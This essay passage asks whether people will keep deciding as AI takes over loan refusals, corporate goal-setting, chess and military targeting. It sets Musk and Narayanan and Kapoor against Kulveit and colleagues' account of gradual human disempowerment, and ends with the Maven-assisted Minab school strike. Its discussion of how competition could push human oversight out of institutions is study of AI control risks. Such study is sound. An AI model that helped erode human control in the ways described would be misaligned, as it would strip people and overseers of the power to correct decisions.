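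Courts could also divide the cost of a failure among the parties that contributed to it. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases in which workers had breathed in asbestos fibres at several employers and developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, but nobody could tell whose fibres were responsible. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. A court could similarly divide liability for a wrongful refusal between the software's supplier, the bank and, if she was seriously negligent, the officer. But nobody has a measure for a badly chosen cut-off equivalent to the years and intensity of asbestos exposure.

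### Reasons to keep the requirement

Some researchers have concluded that a human in the loop offers little protection. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* quotes two of their descriptions, "procedural theater" and "comforting distraction". The evidence that reviewers miss errors supports this conclusion, but catching errors is only one reason to involve a person.

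Another is that people need a way to contest decisions. A second look at the same screen may add nothing, but the shopkeeper knows that the council dug up his street, which the software did not take into account. If he can tell someone with the power to change the decision, she can correct it even if she is no better than the software at predicting default. This is an argument for the UK's right of challenge, which directs human attention to cases where someone has new information.

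But the right helps only people who use it. If an applicant doesn't understand the letter or doesn't have time to contest the automatic refusal, the refusal stands. The Biden White House observed in its guidance *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback* that people often have no alternative to an automated system or must go through a cumbersome process to reach one.

A new Washington State law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit, even if the patient doesn't ask, according to Just Tech. The law focuses human review on refusals, which the ICO found recruiters were approving at a glance. A bank could do the same by having an officer read the accounts behind every refusal, though the officer would still need the time and authority to change the result.

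Dignity is a separate reason. The shopkeeper may reasonably want someone to consider his circumstances, and not only how people with similar records have behaved, even if this doesn't change how accurate the bank's decisions are on average. An officer who signs without reading doesn't consider them. If the bank then told him that a person had considered his case, that would be worse than admitting that a machine had refused him, because he would not know to ask for a person to consider it.

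He also needs someone who is accountable for the refusal. The officer can explain that his score was below the cut-off, but only the credit committee can explain why the cut-off is set at that level, or change it. If the law lets him question only the officer, his answer will come from someone who cannot change the cut-off.

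## Will people keep deciding if it slows the system down?

A bank that has an officer review the applicant's accounts before every loan refusal spends more on each application than a rival that leaves refusals to software. If borrowers prefer the cheaper, quicker bank, the first bank may have to drop the officer's review or lose customers. Some writers expect this kind of competition to push people out of decisions, even where the law favors keeping them or customers want them to stay.

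### Some cells worked out by hand

Elon Musk, whose companies develop AI and robots, said in an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison that companies made up purely of AI and robots "will vastly outperform any corporations that have people in the loop". He expected this to happen very quickly, and he used spreadsheets to explain why. "Computer" was once a job, he said, and people doing calculations filled 20 or 30 floors of a skyscraper. A laptop with a spreadsheet can now do far more than all of them, but the spreadsheet would be much worse if people still worked out some of the cells by hand.

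Computer scientists have a formula, Amdahl's law, for the part of this argument that concerns speed. Let h be the share of the original working time that people still need, and let s be how many times faster a machine does the rest. Then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a loan application used to take 100 minutes, and software now does 95 minutes of that work in one minute. If an officer still spends five minutes on each file, the bank handles a file about 17 times faster than before. Even instantaneous software would raise that only to 20 times, because the officer would still take five minutes, but a rival bank without an officer wouldn't have this limit.

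How much the delay matters depends on what the time is worth. The shopkeeper won't mind waiting another five minutes for his loan, but a share trader might lose money in less than a second. For the bank, the main cost is the officer's pay. If five minutes of her time costs £5 and a bad loan costs £20,000, her review pays for itself if it prevents one bad loan in every 4,000 applications, after allowing for any mistakes she introduces.

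If the bank loses only £1,000 of profit by wrongly refusing a solvent customer, the reviewer has to prevent one wrong refusal in every 200 applications to cover her cost. The shopkeeper may lose far more than £1,000, but his loss doesn't appear in the bank's accounts. Competition is therefore most likely to remove reviews that mainly protect people outside the bank.

### From sums to aims

Whether the rest of Musk's analogy works depends on what is in the cells. Once the manager has chosen a discount rate, each return has only one correct present value, so nothing is lost when a program calculates it. But someone chose the 7 per cent in cell B1 rather than getting it from a formula, just as someone decided what the people in Musk's skyscraper should calculate.

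An AI agent could fill in those cells too, and people can check some of the answers later. The manager can compare a sales forecast with actual sales, and if an AI system forecasts better than she does, she should probably use its figures. But she has no similar way to check how much risk the owners should take, or whether a bank should accept lower profits to keep local shops open. Software can work out what each choice would cost, but the owners or directors still have to decide whether the result is worth it.

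Musk could reply that if software picks goals that make a company grow faster, companies with other goals will shrink, whatever anyone thinks companies are for. This argument is stronger than the analogy, but it only predicts which goals survive, and doesn't show that they are good or who gives them to the winning companies. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, calls Musk's ideas about how to set goals for AI "confused at best". In the interview, Musk wanted engineers to build a debugger that traces an AI system's mistake to its origin, as a programmer traces a bug to one line of code, but someone would still have to recognise the mistake.

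Amdahl's law also assumes that the machine has to wait for the person. The bank's credit committee doesn't delay the software, because it chooses a cut-off in advance and the software applies it to thousands of files. Pressure for speed should therefore stop people from deciding individual cases well before it stops them from setting policy.

### The case that people stay in charge

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and they think this takes neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades, because companies must turn new methods into products and then reorganise themselves to use those products. Even when AI is far more advanced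 than it was in 2025, they expect people and organisations to hold most of the control, and controlling AI to become a growing share of everyone's job.

They argue, partly from history, that more capable tools give their users more power. People can do far more than their distant ancestors because they have better tools, while their brains have hardly changed. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, adds their argument that intelligence alone does not bring power or control. They also doubt that AI will become meaningfully better than people at predicting world politics or at mass persuasion.

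In the slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan compares the coming change to the industrial revolution, which redefined almost all work. He predicts that most tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He also recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, yet forecasters expect radiology to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and doesn't attribute the expected growth to anything radiologists do better than AI. The radiology example is good evidence that people can keep their jobs after a machine matches their performance, but weaker evidence that they keep making the decisions, because a hospital might keep its radiologists mainly so that someone is liable.

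The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises a similar doubt. It describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. Such an executive would have formal control of her company, much as the loan officer has formal control of her files.

In November 2026 the two researchers and a colleague published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), an essay that announces a research organisation called STABL. They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace, but they put more stress on how far AI may go. The 2025 essay rejected scenarios of very rapid take-off, but the three now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and plan to test for it regularly.

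Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. Musk's prediction recognizes the potential but ignores the obstacles. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. In medicine, for instance, they accept that clinical trials may delay new drugs more than discovery does, and ask how to make trials faster.

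Kapoor and colleagues are therefore less likely to side with the loan officer than they first appear. They would presumably want to know what her five minutes achieve before defending them. If human slowness keeps people in charge, a programme to remove bottlenecks could also remove some of their control.

They also report a "growing chasm" between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This resembles the difference between sums and aims, except that people's control over aims doesn't depend on machines being worse. Research can be done well or badly, so AI may get better at it, and people could then lose any control they keep because machines do open-ended work poorly.

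### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the same history of calculation to reach the opposite conclusion. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still had to understand when and why to use them. AI systems can increasingly do both. People used to move into more complex work when a machine took over a simple task, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI may do the more complex work too.

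Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about institutions. People influence companies and governments deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but these institutions also respond to people because they need them. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens productive, and one that needs a large army has had a reason to give ordinary people political rights. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American GDP in pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, so companies mostly serve people who earn their money by working for companies. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

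A future state that lives on taxes from AI companies could resemble today's oil states, which can more easily ignore their citizens. Officials and soldiers also restrain a government because they can refuse an order. If machines do their work, the government no longer has to worry about them refusing.

Competition pushes companies to let machines decide. Companies that keep strict human oversight "would likely find themselves at a significant competitive disadvantage", according to Kulveit and colleagues, because AI systems decide faster and eventually better. Companies can also copy a system in minutes, whereas training a person takes years. Once employers expect a task to be automated, they have less reason to train anyone to do it, which makes automation more necessary. A bank that plans to do without loan officers in five years is unlikely to teach new ones to read accounts today.

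All of this could happen without any machine disobeying. The shopkeeper's bank might use AI to score applicants, its credit committee might use it to choose the cut-off, and the regulator might use it to inspect the bank. Each system could do what its users asked, and a person could sign at every stage, without anyone working out whether small shops should be able to borrow. People might even grow richer as they lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment", and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-driven businesses outbid them.

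Some remedies would only move the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Their paper argues from incentives and historical comparisons, so it can't show how strong the effect will be. The oil states are a mixed precedent, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that established institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while AI still needed people's judgement, institutions would still need people too.

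### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides think that institutions matter and that making each AI system follow its instructions is not enough. Their disagreement is largely about facts:

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kulveit and colleagues | What evidence would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast will organisations hand over decisions? | Over decades, as organisations change | As fast as competition forces them to | The share of major decisions that companies leave to AI each year |
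| Can AI also do the directing? | People will specify the work and control AI | AI can increasingly reason about when and how to use its abilities | Results on long, open-ended tasks |
| Can people keep control without drastic measures? | Yes | Probably not, and nobody has a plausible plan | Whether rules that bind all competitors survive |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Until someone publishes such figures, the evidence is indirect. Claude Code's switch to an AI reviewer is an example of a quick handover, though users still often correct the tool's plans.

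The experiments on doctors also partly support each position. A hospital that dropped the doctors' review could gain both speed and quality where the AI was more accurate, but it would lose quality where the doctors were better.

Law can reduce the competitive pressure to leave people out of decisions. If every bank has to involve a person in a refusal, as some of the rules on automated decisions encourage, the requirement still slows each bank down, but none falls behind its domestic rivals. This works only where the law applies, and a borrower who can apply to a foreign lender online may go there instead.

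### What happened to human and engine teams

In chess, people had plenty of time to find out whether they still improved a machine's decisions. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the former world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers. With them, the match ended 3–3, apparently because the computers prevented the tactical mistakes that had made the difference before.

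In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and chess programs. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. The amateurs were much weaker players, but they were good at deciding which positions to examine and at comparing the programs' suggestions. A team of people and programs was still winning such events in 2014.

The advantage then faded, and no single match marks the end of it. It had probably gone, at ordinary playing speeds, by about 2020, after engines that learned from games against themselves had greatly improved computer play. The size of the gap explains why. Chess ratings predict a player's average score per game as

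expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is how many points stronger the opponent is. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating, the highest any person has reached, was 2,882, while the best engines are at about 3,600 on lists of computer games. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but a gap of 700 points would mean that Carlsen scored fewer than two points in 100 games. A player who overruled such an engine would have to recognise its rare mistakes without spoiling its good moves, which is the same problem that a reviewer of very accurate software faces.

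Lack of time doesn't fully account for the result. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. They still choose openings, decide which lines their computers should examine longer and try to steer the game towards positions that engines misjudge. Yet nearly all games in recent world championship finals have been draws. People contribute a little, but rarely enough to beat an opponent with a good engine. Slowing the system down therefore doesn't restore a person's influence if the machine is better at the task.

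This supports Musk on choosing moves. But chess has a fixed goal, and Narayanan argues in his slides that "most tasks aren't like chess". He says people are limited in chess by how much they can calculate, and in medical research by how much they know. An engine can't overcome a lack of knowledge just by calculating more.

People also still decide what chess is for. Players prepare with engines but compete without them, because organisers ban engines during games and spectators want to watch people. In matches between engines, organisers often choose unbalanced opening positions because the engines would otherwise draw too many games. Banks may find it hard to copy chess, because fans will pay to watch fallible human players but few borrowers would pay a higher interest rate for a human loan officer.

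### Choosing targets at speed

The speed of a decision can matter much more in war than at a bank. The American military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify possible targets in data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

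A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in sequence would mean one every 86 seconds. But many people work in parallel:

time per target = 86.4 seconds × number of teams

If 50 teams shared the work equally, each would have 72 minutes per target. Staff may also have examined some targets months before the war, so the rate alone can't show that anyone approved a strike in a minute and a half. To judge how much attention each target received, we would need to know how many people reviewed it, for how long and with what evidence.

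One of the first strikes shows why the quality of that evidence matters. On the opening day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

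Bloomberg's account relies on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. They listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline goes further than the officials' list, because AI is only one of the four causes and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

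David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision at Minab, but that is his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said in June that a person makes the final decision. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran within Maven at the time of the strike. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude played in it.

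The statement could be true whether or not the officer had much control. An officer who compared recent images with the recommendation, saw a school and approved the strike anyway would have made the final decision. So would one who saw only an old image and a label, and had no reason to suspect that children were there. The second officer could have refused, but wouldn't have known there was a reason to. Kulveit and colleagues count on soldiers being able to question or refuse orders, and a soldier who depends on the machine for the facts is less able to do either. Time pressure makes this worse, since people in a hurry tend to react to whatever is most noticeable.

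Nobody has made public what Maven displayed about the school, who reviewed it, how long they spent or whether they could have requested newer images. Without that information, we cannot tell whether Maven introduced the error or passed on one already in the intelligence. Analysts without Maven might have made the same mistake from those old images, although they might also have had fewer targets to review.

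*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at earlier uses of the system. It found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, and reported that harm rose when the military introduced it. This doesn't show that the software caused the rise, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed. But it is a reason not to assume that faster analysis gives commanders a more accurate picture.

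After the Minab school strike, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, tightened its targeting procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An automated check might well detect that an image is years old, and it would take little time. People would also be relying on a second machine to detect the first one's errors.

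Hudson criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account when a strike causes serious civilian harm. Such a rule would leave most strikes as fast as before, causing delay only when there was a strong reason to doubt the system. Commanders may still resist it because an enemy doesn't have to stop when they do, whereas a bank's domestic rivals can all be made to follow the same law.
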